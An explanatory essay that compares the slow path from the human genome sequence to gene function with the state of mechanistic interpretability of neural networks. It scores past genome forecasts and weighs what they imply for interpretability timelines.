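# From genome sequence to biological function: what the delay implies for interpretability timelines

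## Why is a full readout of a genome or a neural network not an explanation of it?

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and functional genomics is the study of what the parts of a genome do. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that began in 1990, published a draft of the human sequence in 2001 and finished in 2003, but biologists are still working out what much of that sequence does. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, have a similar problem. They can read every number inside a trained network, but they can explain few of the mechanisms that those numbers make up. The field that looks for such explanations is mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short. Genomics has had more than two decades to work from a readout toward an explanation, so its record offers one way to estimate how long interpretability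 might need.

### DNA, genes and regulatory elements

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T, and a sequence is the order of those letters. The 2003 human sequence covered over 90% of the genome, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's fact sheet *Human Genome Project*. In 2022, *The complete sequence of a human genome* closed the remaining gaps in every chromosome except the Y, giving a sequence of 3,054,815,472 letters.

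A gene usually means a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a protein, and proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell. An enzyme copies the gene into a related molecule, messenger RNA, and a ribosome then assembles a protein from that copy. The 2022 sequence has 19,969 predicted protein-coding genes. They take up less than 2% of the genome, according to *Genetics by the Numbers* (2024), from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences.

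Some of the other 98% consists of regulatory elements, which are stretches of DNA that code for no protein but affect when, where or how strongly a gene is used. MedlinePlus' *What is noncoding DNA?* explains that they provide sites where proteins called transcription factors can attach. Enhancers are regulatory elements where several of these proteins gather and start the copying of a gene. The human genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers and perhaps millions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, and some lie millions of letters away from the gene they affect. Each enhancer can influence several genes, and a gene can depend on more than one of them. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the magazine it was "embarrassing" that 25 years after the Human Genome Project nobody knows where all the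 enhancers are, let alone which genes they control.

A muscle cell and a skin cell carry essentially the same DNA but use different genes. The sequence does not list which genes each cell uses or which enhancer acts on which gene, so researchers in functional genomics have to find these things out by measurement and experiment. They compare gene activity between organs, between stages of development, or between healthy and diseased tissue. They also make perturbations, which are deliberate changes to one part to see what follows. PHG Foundation's *Functional genomics* (2024) describes how gene-editing tools such as CRISPR let researchers alter many genes and regulatory regions in a single experiment. If a change disables a gene altogether, geneticists call it a knockout.

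The people who sequenced the human genome knew how much work remained. In 2003, the year the project ended, Dunham, Beare and Collins wrote in *The Characteristics of Human Genes* that humans had read their code and now had to understand it. The first task they listed was a complete catalogue of the genes.

### Weights, neurons and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Numbers that stand for the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, enter the first layer. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer's numbers are the output. A neuron is a single computing unit inside a layer. In a common simple form it works like this:

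activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant offset. The neuron multiplies each x by its weight, adds the products and b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights stay fixed after training, but this output, called the activation, changes with the input.

A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the billions or even trillions of weights in a large language model. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, the weights start at random values, and the algorithm adjusts them trillions of times in whatever direction makes the correct next word slightly more likely. Researchers can read out every weight and record every activation on any prompt, but the magazine writes that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". *Visualizing Weights*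 (2021) compares understanding a network from its weights to working out what a large computer program does from its compiled machine instructions.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can run it and get its exact output for a given input, whereas nobody can compute a person from a DNA sequence. But each run produces only one output. It doesn't explain why the network produced that output or tell us in general how the network behaves on inputs nobody has tried.

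A small circuit shows what an explanation would add to a full readout. A feature is a pattern of activation, in one neuron or across many, that researchers take to represent one concept. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out a step of computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced several circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, including one that detects cars. Earlier layers hold features for car windows and wheels. A neuron in a later layer combines them, and it responds more strongly to windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the two weights is 1 and the offset is −1.5. A window above a wheel gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the neuron fires. A window alone gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. Someone who knows this can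 say what the weights are for and predict that turning their arrangement upside down should produce a detector of upside-down cars.

Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the car signal spread over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs, instead of staying in its own neuron. They called this superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. This is geometrically possible because a layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If few concepts are active at once, later layers can still distinguish them.

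Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things, make a neural network hard to interpret. InceptionV1 has one that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between concepts.

The usual remedy has been a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. If x is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

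x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of one feature, and nearly all the f's are zero on any given input. Researchers then study the f's in place of the neurons. What they learn is about the stand-in, and it carries over to the original only as far as the approximation holds.

Researchers now dispute how much of this detour the field needed. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has withdrawn the paper's interpretation of the car-and-dog example. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing later in the network recovers the scattered car signal, and that most neurons in modern models are interpretable as they are. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers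 understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

### The two fields side by side

| Genome | Neural network | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence | Weights | A fixed record that researchers can read in full |
| Gene activity | Activations | Changes with circumstances while the record stays the same |
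| Gene knockout | Ablation (setting a neuron or feature to zero) | Disables one part to see what changes |
| Gene annotation | Feature label | A recorded statement of what a part does |
| Cell type | Kind of text in the prompt | The context that determines which parts are active |

Of these methods, ablation most resembles its genetic counterpart, the knockout, in daily practice, though it is far easier to do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a language model ran, and the model's loss, the standard measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Geneticists cannot silence the weakest nine-tenths of a cell's gene activity and see what still works.

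People in the field draw the comparison themselves. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho described a future in which developers shape a network as it grows, the way a gardener shapes a bonsai. Roelof Botha, an interviewer who had worked in genetics, said this sounded like a parallel to the Human Genome Project, in that people first read the DNA and understand the building blocks, then edit them to cure diseases or improve crops. "We think about that analogy a lot," Ho answered. Goodfire has also worked with the Arc Institute on models trained on DNA. Ho expects researchers to decode neural networks fully by 2028, but he admitted to being "very biased" about how far they can be understood.

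In the interview, Botha moves rather quickly from reading to editing and spends half a sentence on the step in between, which is understanding what has been read. That step is the one that has taken genomics so long.

Other fields besides genomics also offer models for interpretability. Quanta Magazine's article on language models draws on neuroscience, and Olah and colleagues draw on the early microscope and the discovery of cells. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more generally that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should investigate it as they would an organism, by finding its working parts, identifying what each one does and testing the result by intervention. Genomics adds to these comparisons a date on which the readout was essentially complete and a long record of what came after.

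### Three levels of understanding

"Understanding" a genome or a network can mean at least three different achievements, and they do not arrive together.

The least demanding standard for an explanation is that the parts have labels. An annotation records what a part does, and coverage is the share of parts that have one. Even a basic label can stay unsettled for a long time. In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) merged the three main catalogues of human protein-coding genes. All three agreed on 19,268 genes and disagreed on 2,603, almost 12% of the total. The dispute was only about whether each gene codes for a protein, which is a much more basic question than what the protein does.

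A label can also be accurate but leave out what a neuron contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards the name "John" in two unrelated settings: questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires never mentions John.

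A stronger kind of understanding lets researchers predict what will change before they disable a gene or edit a weight. Olah and colleagues propose this standard for circuits. For one family of neurons, which detect curves, they also set all the weights by hand according to their own account of the mechanism, and the result behaved much like the original. Measuring an effect after the fact is easier but proves less, and it can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that when researchers switched off part of a language model, other parts took over its function, so a small effect does not show that the missing part was inactive.

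The most demanding level is being able to rule a behaviour out. A hospital that uses a model to read scans, or a government worried about a model that helps build weapons, wants to know that a particular output will never occur, whatever the input. Testing cannot establish this, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts just ten fragments long. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers explained it by looking inside the model, where they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

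Looking inside a network helps, but ruling something out also requires knowing about the parts that nobody has explained. Researchers can account for how a network detects cars by finding the car circuit, but to show that nothing else in the network can trigger the same response, they need some understanding of everything else in it. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that their curve detectors detect curves, and conceded that these did not fully exclude some rare other trigger. Biologists face the same problem. Maquedano and colleagues note that nobody can demonstrate that a candidate stretch of DNA does not code for a protein, which is one reason doubtful genes stay in the catalogues for years.

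These distinctions matter when forecasters use genomics to predict progress in interpretability. They take the time genomics needed to get from one milestone to another as a first estimate for interpretability, so the milestones have to match. The year by which most human genes had some label is of little use for estimating when developers will be able to rule out a dangerous behaviour in a network. The forecast also depends on whether the cause of the delay in genomics applies to networks. If the cause was slow laboratory experiments, interpretability ought to move faster because researchers can run an ablation in seconds, but networks may well share the problem if the cause was that a part's role depends on its context. A single case also gives no idea of the spread of possible outcomes, so it should shift a forecast less than a dozen similar cases would. The choice of starting date is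 also a matter of judgement. The human sequence took thirteen years to produce, while a network's weights are readable as soon as training ends, and forecasters could count from the first circuits that researchers traced or start again with every new model.

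## What was forecast for the human genome, and what happened?

Most forecasts about the human genome dealt with when researchers would finish the sequence, how many genes they would find and how medicine would benefit. Few people predicted when biologists would know what the genes do, though that knowledge is the closest parallel to what interpretability researchers want from a neural network. The clearest such prediction came only in 2020, when the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) forecast that biologists would know the function of every human gene by 2030.

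### Finishing the sequence

The planners of the Human Genome Project allowed 15 years and $3 billion, and expected the full sequence in 2005. When work began in 1990, sequencing technology could not yet handle three billion letters, and Collins, McKusick and Jegalian recall in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that there was very little reason to feel confident about the date. In 1998 the project's leaders moved the date up to 2003. Francis Collins, the physician who directed NHGRI and led the public project, set out the new schedule in his May 1999 Shattuck Lecture to the Massachusetts Medical Society, published as *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins 1999).

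At a ceremony for the first draft of the human genome on June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton promised a "virtually error-free final draft" in less than three years, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). The project announced an essentially complete sequence in April 2003. According to WashU's *Orchestrating an Era of Genomic Medicine*, this was two years ahead of the original schedule and under budget.

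Some intermediate dates slipped slightly. In 1999 Collins expected a working draft of at least 90% of the genome by the spring of 2000. At the June ceremony he reported that the project had mapped 97% of the genome and sequenced 85% of that. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected the finishing work to end in 2002, but it ran into 2003.

Calling the main forecast a success seems fair, because the 2003 sequence met the project's own standard and served most purposes. By a stricter standard, the forecast could count as badly late. In the Shattuck Lecture, Collins promised "the complete DNA sequence", but the first nine-tenths or so took 13 years and the rest, excluding the Y chromosome, took another 19. Anyone forecasting when biologists will understand *every* gene, or when researchers will explain *all* of a network, should therefore expect the last part to take a disproportionate share of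 the time.

Forecasters underestimated how fast the cost of sequencing would fall. Around the time of the draft genome, Collins predicted that sequencing one person's genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. In 2014 the sequencing company Illumina said it had reached that price, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN, and in 2020 the Chinese-founded company MGI presented a machine meant to sequence a genome for $100. Collins's later, shorter-range forecast was more accurate. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), he reported that the cost of sequencing had fallen about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and he expected the $1,000 genome in three to five years. Illumina made its announcement four years later.

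### How many genes are there?

In 1992 Bernadine Healy, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, told Congress that humans have well over 100,000 genes. Collins put the number at about 80,000 in 1999. Craig Venter, whose company Celera Genomics had raced the public project, gave a figure of about 50,000 in June 2000. By February 2001, a week after both teams had published their drafts, Collins had lowered his estimate to 31,000 or 32,000 (Harvard Magazine, 2001). The count is now about 20,000.

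These errors also distorted measures of progress. In the Shattuck Lecture, Collins said that researchers had already located about half of the 80,000 genes. That would be about 40,000, twice the actual number of protein-coding genes. The gene map of the time held more than 38,000 tags, short stretches of DNA copied from active genes, but many of them cannot have marked a separate protein-coding gene. Both the number of genes found and the total were therefore too high.

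Geneticists also bet on the number of human genes. The British bioinformatician Ewan Birney started a betting pool, GeneSweep, at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in May 2000, and it ran for three years. According to Ledbetter and Utz's *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, Birney repeatedly had to add footnotes to the rules because participants kept asking about cases where it was unclear what should count as a gene.

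*Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?* (Genome Biology, 2003) counted 165 bets on the number of human genes. The average was 61,170, about three times today's figure. That tally was incomplete, since Ledbetter and Utz count more than 460 bets and the winning bet was lower than any it included. Lee Rowen of the Institute for Systems Biology won with 25,947, against an official count of 24,847. Later work lowered the count again, which made the winning bet almost 30% too high.

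Birney says the guesses were high because people assumed that a human must need far more genes than *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with around 20,000. Hugues Roest-Crollius, a French researcher, had better evidence. Roest-Crollius' group had compared human DNA with pufferfish DNA, counted the matches and divided by the typical number of matches in a known gene. The result was an estimate of between 27,000 and somewhere in the 30,000s. Birney heard the talk and thought the speaker was mad.

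Having data did not guarantee a good estimate, though. John Quackenbush of the Institute for Genomic Research published a paper on the gene count in the same issue of *Nature Genetics* as Roest-Crollius and bet on 118,253 genes, more than four times as many. He added that the number was "guaranteed to be absolutely wrong".

### A visit to the doctor in 2010

Collins ended the Shattuck Lecture with an imaginary patient. In 2010 John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests. A week later he learns that he has 2.5 times the average risk of coronary artery disease, four times the risk of colon cancer and six times the risk of lung cancer. Drugs prescribed to suit his genes bring his heart risk down to normal. He plans to have regular colonoscopies from the age of 45 and, shaken by the news about lung cancer, gives up smoking. Collins made up three of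 the genes in John's results to stand for discoveries that researchers had yet to make.

Other forecasts from those years were similar. At the White House ceremony, Clinton said that genome science would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", but gave no date. Venter saw at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". At a press briefing afterward, Collins predicted that within ten years people would be able to find out which common illnesses their genes put them at risk of, and that in 15 or 20 years there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" (*White House Press Briefing*, 2000).

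Collins and McKusick (2001) predicted in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* that genetic tests for disease risk and drug response would reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so", and that drugs designed with the help of genomics would follow soon after. In a talk at Harvard Medical School the same month, Collins went further and said that scientists would understand the genetic basis of most diseases by 2010.

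By 2010 geneticists had run many genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people to find variants that are more common in those with a disease. They found many variants, but most had weak effects, whereas John's results were based on the assumption that two genes could more than double someone's risk of heart disease. Collins conceded that together the variants accounted for only a small fraction of the inherited risk of common diseases, so predictions for individuals were still quite limited.

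Joyner and Paneth (2019) reviewed the lecture's predictions twenty years later, in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, and concluded that they had not come true. Both openly criticize the promises made for genetic medicine, but the record supports their conclusion about John's visit.

### What Collins and Varmus thought had arrived

Collins was more generous in a 2010 *Nature* article that assessed six forecasts he had made for that year. He had predicted genetic tests for a dozen conditions, ways to reduce the risk for several of them, and primary-care doctors beginning to practise genetic medicine. He had also predicted that embryo testing would be widely available and fiercely debated, that the United States would ban genetic discrimination, and that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. He judged that all six had come true, with some caveats.

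That verdict is defensible, but the list was easy to satisfy. The forecast about tests required only that they exist, and the one about access predicted no change. The list leaves out the more ambitious claim that scientists would understand most diseases by 2010. The wording also differs between sources. Collins said that the *Nature* list was verbatim, but his slides from two months later, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010), have "reasonably effective" federal solutions to discrimination and privacy where the *Nature* list has a ban. Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination in 2008, so the forecast holds up fairly well in both versions.

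Whether the forecast about risk testing came true depends on its wording. By 2010 companies were selling tests of genetic risk directly to the public, as Collins had predicted at the press briefing. Collins took one and found the results "rather riveting", despite doubts about how valid or useful many of them were. Varmus (2010), in *Ten Years On*, complained that these tests had no outside standards for accuracy and no demonstrated medical benefit.

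Harold Varmus, then head of the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, was also more critical of the decade as a whole. He said that only "a handful of major changes" had entered routine care, such as a few cancer treatments and some tests of drug response, and that most came from discoveries older than the genome sequence. Collins too called the effects on medicine modest so far, and accepted that the project had not directly affected most people's health care. They differed mainly over how much credit the genome deserved. One of Collins's examples of success was the leukaemia drug imatinib. That example rather supports Varmus, because doctors were already testing the drug on patients, under the name STI-571, when the draft genome appeared.

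Varmus also explained that doctors were a long way from sequencing their patients' genomes because the data were difficult to interpret. The price had fallen enormously and was no longer the obstacle. He put the point more bluntly to the New York Times that June, calling genomics "a way to do science, not medicine".

In 2000, Collins expected treatment to be transformed between about 2015 and 2020. In 2010 he was still optimistic but expected the change to come later, telling HealthDay (2010) that most of the revolution lay ahead "in the next 10 to 20 years", or between 2020 and 2030.

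### The forecasts for 2020

Collins and colleagues expected that by 2020 doctors would take a molecular fingerprint of every tumour and choose the treatment to match. They also expected that genetic tests to predict a patient's response would be standard practice for many drugs. In 2021, twenty years after the draft genome, GEN asked specialists how such forecasts had turned out.

The forecast for cancer was the most accurate. Jesse Salk, an oncologist, said that doctors routinely used molecular markers to choose treatments for lung, breast, colorectal and other cancers. He thought that Collins had been more right than Collins probably realized, but that researchers had probably found only a minority of the useful molecular fingerprints and that a shortage of treatments limited what doctors could do with them. Drug-response testing had spread much less. Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's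 Research Hospital said that a few hospitals tested patients before prescribing, but that the practice was still relatively rare in the United States and elsewhere.

According to GEN, Collins had expected gene therapy to succeed for a few conditions by 2010. The magazine counts two US approvals, one in 2017 for a rare inherited form of blindness and one in 2019 for spinal muscular atrophy, and says the forecast came true "just a little later". Seven years is a long delay for a ten-year forecast, though a treatment can work in trials well before regulators approve it. GEN also found Collins's forecasts "fairly accurate overall", but several of the specialists it consulted ran companies in the fields they were assessing.

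Another forecast for 2020 is almost impossible to score. Collins and colleagues expected gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness to be coming onto the market. But in the Shattuck Lecture, Collins had counted insulin made with engineered genes as a gene-based drug. Regulators approved that insulin in 1982, so by that definition the diabetes part of the forecast came true long before Collins made it.

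### When will biologists know what every gene does?

In June 2000 Clinton listed discovering the function of every human gene as one of the next tasks, but set no deadline. Venter said at the press briefing that characterizing the genes and the rest of the information in the genome would take "most of this century".

Twenty years later NHGRI was far more ambitious. Its strategic plan, which Green and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2020, has ten "bold predictions" for 2030. The second, as worded on the plan's web page (NHGRI, 2020), is that "the biological function(s) of every human gene will be known" and that such knowledge will be "the rule rather than the exception" for elements outside genes.

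*Bold predictions for human genomics by 2030* (2021), a post on the biochemistry blog Sandwalk, quotes the plan's warning that most of its ten predictions were "unlikely to be fully attained". The predictions were meant to inspire people and start discussion. Eric Green, then NHGRI's director, told GEN that the Human Genome Project's success with audacious goals had encouraged this use of predictions. It is therefore unfair to treat the 2030 date as NHGRI's best estimate, and risky for anyone else to rely on it as a forecast.

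How close biologists are to knowing the functions of all human genes depends on what counts as knowing a function. The most favourable recent figure comes from Feuermann and colleagues (2025), whose compendium in *Nature* lists at least one function for about 82% of human protein-coding genes. They inferred functions from the evolutionary history of gene families, so they could assign a human gene a function found experimentally in a related gene in another species. A gene with a listed function may also have others that are not listed. Even by this standard, about 3,600 of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes have no listed function.

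A stricter test is to knock out each gene in a living animal. An international consortium of mouse geneticists does this with the mouse counterparts of human genes. *The Deep Genome Project*, a proposal to extend the consortium's work, estimated that about 9,000 of these genes would still not have been knocked out in 2021. It argues that stopping there would be like ending the Human Genome Project after 11 chromosomes. More genes will have been knocked out since then, but the comparison shows how far coverage can fall when the standard is an experiment on the gene itself rather than an inferred function.

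Even an experiment may show only that a gene matters, not what it does. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed genes from a bacterium until the cell had little more than it needed to live and grow in the laboratory. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, which they published in 2016, had 473 genes. The researchers did not know the function of 149 of them, almost a third. They knew that the cell grew badly or died without these genes, but not why. The human genome has more than forty times as many protein-coding genes, and they work differently in different kinds of cell.

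The part of the prediction about non-coding elements looks even weaker. In 2012 the ENCODE project, which catalogues working parts of the genome, assigned some biochemical function to 80% of human DNA, but many geneticists deny that this is function in any useful sense. Regulatory elements matter most here, and the map of one kind, enhancers, was still incomplete in 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

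Another of the ten predictions was that by 2030 doctors would be able to predict the medical effect of any variant they found in a patient's DNA, making the label "variant of uncertain significance" obsolete. The label can do harm. Laura Hercher, a genetic counselling expert at Sarah Lawrence College, told GEN about a study in which a significant number of women with an uncertain variant in a breast cancer gene had both breasts removed, which suggests that their surgeons had overestimated the risk. Fitzsimons (2025) reports in *Mapping Genetic Variants and Their Ties to Disease* that an international effort to work out what such variants do is on track to map 1,000 genes by 2030, or about 5% of protein-coding genes. This could resolve a good share of the uncertain results if the scientists choose the genes that matter most to patients, but it will not make the label obsolete.

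The 2030 prediction will almost certainly fail if "every" is taken literally. It would be much more likely to come true if it only required nearly every protein-coding gene to have at least one recorded function, especially if biologists accept functions that AI models predict, though whether they should is a separate question. *On Using Large Language Models to Understand the Language of Life* (2026) describes the growing use of such models in biology but concludes that scientists are "still far from predicting human biology".

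### The scores

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human sequence (project planners) | By 1990 | 2005 | Announced in 2003, last gaps outside the Y chromosome closed in 2022 | Met early, by the project's own standard |
| Genome for under $1,000 (GEN) | About 2000 | 2030 | Illumina announced it in 2014 | Met 16 years early |
| Genome for under $1,000 (Collins) | 2010 | 2013–2015 | Same | Met |
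| About 80,000 genes (Collins) | 1999 | – | About 20,000 | Four times too high |
| Average GeneSweep bet of 61,170 (Genome Biology) | 2000–2003 | 2003 | 24,847 at the time, now about 20,000 | Two to three times too high |
| Genetic tests for a dozen conditions (Collins) | About 2000 | 2010 | Available, often of limited use | Met |
| US ban on genetic discrimination (Collins) | About 2000 | 2010 | Law passed in 2008 | Met |
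| Genetic basis of most diseases understood (Harvard Magazine) | 2001 | 2010 | Small fraction of inherited risk explained for common diseases | Missed |
| John's genetic check-up and tailored prevention (Collins) | 1999 | 2010 | Had not come to pass by 2019 | Missed |
| Gene therapy for a few conditions (GEN) | About 2000 | 2010 | US approvals in 2017 and 2019 | About seven years late |
| Cancer treatment matched to every tumour (Collins and colleagues) | About 2001 | 2020 | Routine for some cancers | Partly met |
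| Drug-response testing standard for many drugs (Collins and colleagues) | About 2001 | 2020 | Still rare in 2021 | Missed |
| Function of every human gene known (NHGRI) | 2020 | 2030 | Some function on record for about 82% | Not yet due, likely to miss |
| Full characterization of the genome (Venter) | 2000 | Late this century | Under way | Not yet due |

Forecasters were too pessimistic about producing the sequence and far too pessimistic about its price. They were too optimistic about medicine whenever a forecast depended on doctors widely using genetic knowledge or on scientists understanding a disease. The medical forecasts that came true on time were mostly about whether a test or a law would exist.

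Dividing the time each advance took by the time its forecaster allowed gives a rough comparison of the errors. The sequence took 13 years instead of 15, a ratio of about 0.9. The $1,000 genome took 14 years instead of 30, or about 0.5. Gene therapy took around 17 years instead of 10, or 1.7. John's check-up was due in 11 years and had not arrived after 20, so its ratio is at least 1.8. Every overdue forecast has only a minimum ratio until it is fulfilled, so an average delay based only on fulfilled forecasts would be too short.

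The successful forecasts were about sequencing, and they are the least useful for interpretability because developers of neural networks have no sequencing stage to predict. Those developers start roughly where geneticists stood in 2003, and most of what geneticists forecast for the next stage came later than predicted.

These ratios support only cautious conclusions. Collins made most of the medical forecasts, so the ratios largely reflect the judgement of one man, who also had a research programme to promote. New treatments need years of trials however well scientists understand the biology, so a drug's late arrival is weak evidence of how quickly that understanding came. The two dated forecasts for gene function itself differ by decades, and neither date has arrived.

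The cautious forecasters have been more accurate so far. In 2002 Varmus wrote that DNA would transform medicine "only gradually, over the course of decades", and nothing since has contradicted that. But almost any pace of progress short of a sudden revolution would fit his forecast.

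## Why did function come so much later than sequence?

Sequencing a genome means repeating one kind of measurement about three billion times, so a better machine speeds up the whole job. Finding out what the parts do takes many different experiments. Even a well-run experiment can miss a part's function if it uses the wrong cells, or disables only one of two parts that do the same work. Cheaper laboratory work helps with some of these obstacles, but others come from how genomes are organized and how biologists choose what to study.

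### Why disabling one part can mislead

A regulatory element may do nothing in most cells and be essential in a few. In bacteria, a single signal often switches a gene on or off, but human genes usually respond to combinations of signals, as the Harvard biologist Karen Adelman told Quanta Magazine. A transcription factor can activate a gene in one cell type and suppress it in another, depending on which other factors are present.

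The number of settings is large. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues trained AlphaGenome, a model that predicts gene regulation from DNA, on 5,930 sets of measurements of the human genome, covering different tissues, cell types and kinds of activity (*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, 2026). A negative result in one cell type is therefore weak evidence about the others. Another problem, according to *Making sense of GWAS* (2015), was that the traditional test of an enhancer removed it from its natural position, because researchers cut it out of its chromosome and attached it to an unrelated gene.

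Disabling a part can also have no visible effect because another part does the same job. If either of two genes can supply an enzyme that the cell needs, knocking out each one separately will make both look dispensable. Researchers have to knock out both together to see what they do, and 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs.

In an experiment on a line of human leukaemia cells, about 4% of the measured effects of raising two genes' activity together clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs together. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) reanalysed the results for 1,000 other genes, which gave 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, and found clear differences in 5,035 of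 them. The experiment turned genes up instead of off, so it is not a direct test of redundancy, but it suggests that single-gene experiments are a good guide to the effects of pairs most of the time, although they are not enough to identify the exceptions.

Many genes also serve several processes, so finding one function can leave others undiscovered. Biologists had closely studied the gene BCL11A for its part in brain development and in making B cells, a type of immune cell, but had overlooked its role in haemoglobin, according to *The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease* (2019). Mice without the gene make too few B cells and die around birth, as *Precision Editing as a Therapeutic Approach for β-Hemoglobinopathies* (2023) describes. A count of genes with at least one known function would have included BCL11A before geneticists found the role that led to a therapy.

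### Signals that do not identify a gene

Genome-wide association studies avoid some of these problems because they start with differences between people and don't require guessing which gene matters. But most common traits depend on very many variants, each with a small effect. Detecting a variant with a tenth of the effect takes roughly a hundred times as many people, and disabling the gene it affects in the laboratory may change the trait too little to measure.

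Fetal haemoglobin, the form of the oxygen-carrying protein that the body makes before birth, is an exception. Some adults keep making more of it than others, and variants in a few places in the genome explain 10% to 50% of this variation within a population. *Genomic approaches to identifying targets for treating β hemoglobinopathies* (2015) attributes this to luck. *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* (2026) calls effects of this size unusual for association studies.

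Even a strong signal only narrows the cause down to a region of DNA. People inherit neighbouring DNA together, so a harmless variant can appear more often in patients because it lies near the causal one. Geneticists summarize each signal as a credible set, a list of variants that probably includes the cause. Avsec and colleagues worked with 18,537 of these sets.

More than 98% of observed human genetic variation is non-coding, according to Avsec and colleagues. When a variant changes a protein, the genetic code shows which building block has changed, but no comparable code exists for enhancers. Researchers have to work out which variant matters, in which cells, and which gene it affects, and that gene may not be the nearest one.

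They also lacked precise enough tools for a long time. *Breaking enhancers to gain insights into developmental defects* (2023) explains that one common method, which uses CRISPR to silence DNA without cutting it, affects about 1,000 letters at a time. This can show that an enhancer matters, but not which of its letters matter. Cutting the DNA with CRISPR usually changes fewer than 30 letters, which narrows the search.

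### Attention to familiar genes

Biologists have also studied some genes far more than others. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) found that after two decades of intense work in molecular genetics, more than a third of protein-coding genes, which it called the "ignorome", had almost no literature or known function.

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) tested how far factors other than a gene's importance could explain how much it is studied. The study used a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties of each human gene, together with what biologists knew about related genes in laboratory animals, to predict accurately how many papers the gene had, the year of its first report, how much funding it received from the US National Institutes of Health, and whether companies had developed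 drugs against it. This suggests that many genes got attention because they were easy to work on early, and kept it afterwards. Some of the same properties could also make a gene matter more to the body, so the result does not prove that the neglected genes are equally important.

The imbalance has persisted even though modern methods measure thousands of genes at once. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) found that little-known genes often turn up in the results, but researchers drop them when they summarize and write up the findings, and later studies do not pick them up again. The same thing seemed to happen early in the pandemic. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that papers on the disease mostly ignored genes that genome-wide experiments had linked to it, unless biologists had already studied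 those genes for other reasons. That analysis was done within months of the outbreak, and the paper acknowledged that follow-up work might already be under way.

Research attention explains the uneven knowledge of genes better than it explains the whole delay between sequence and function. Researchers had already studied BCL11A extensively, but they didn't notice its role in haemoglobin until an association study linked the two.

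### BCL11A, from a statistical signal to a therapy

Sickle-cell disease comes from a fault in a gene for adult haemoglobin. Patients who continue to make fetal haemoglobin after infancy have milder symptoms, because the fetal form takes the place of the faulty adult one. Doctors therefore wanted to raise fetal haemoglobin long before anyone knew which gene controlled it.

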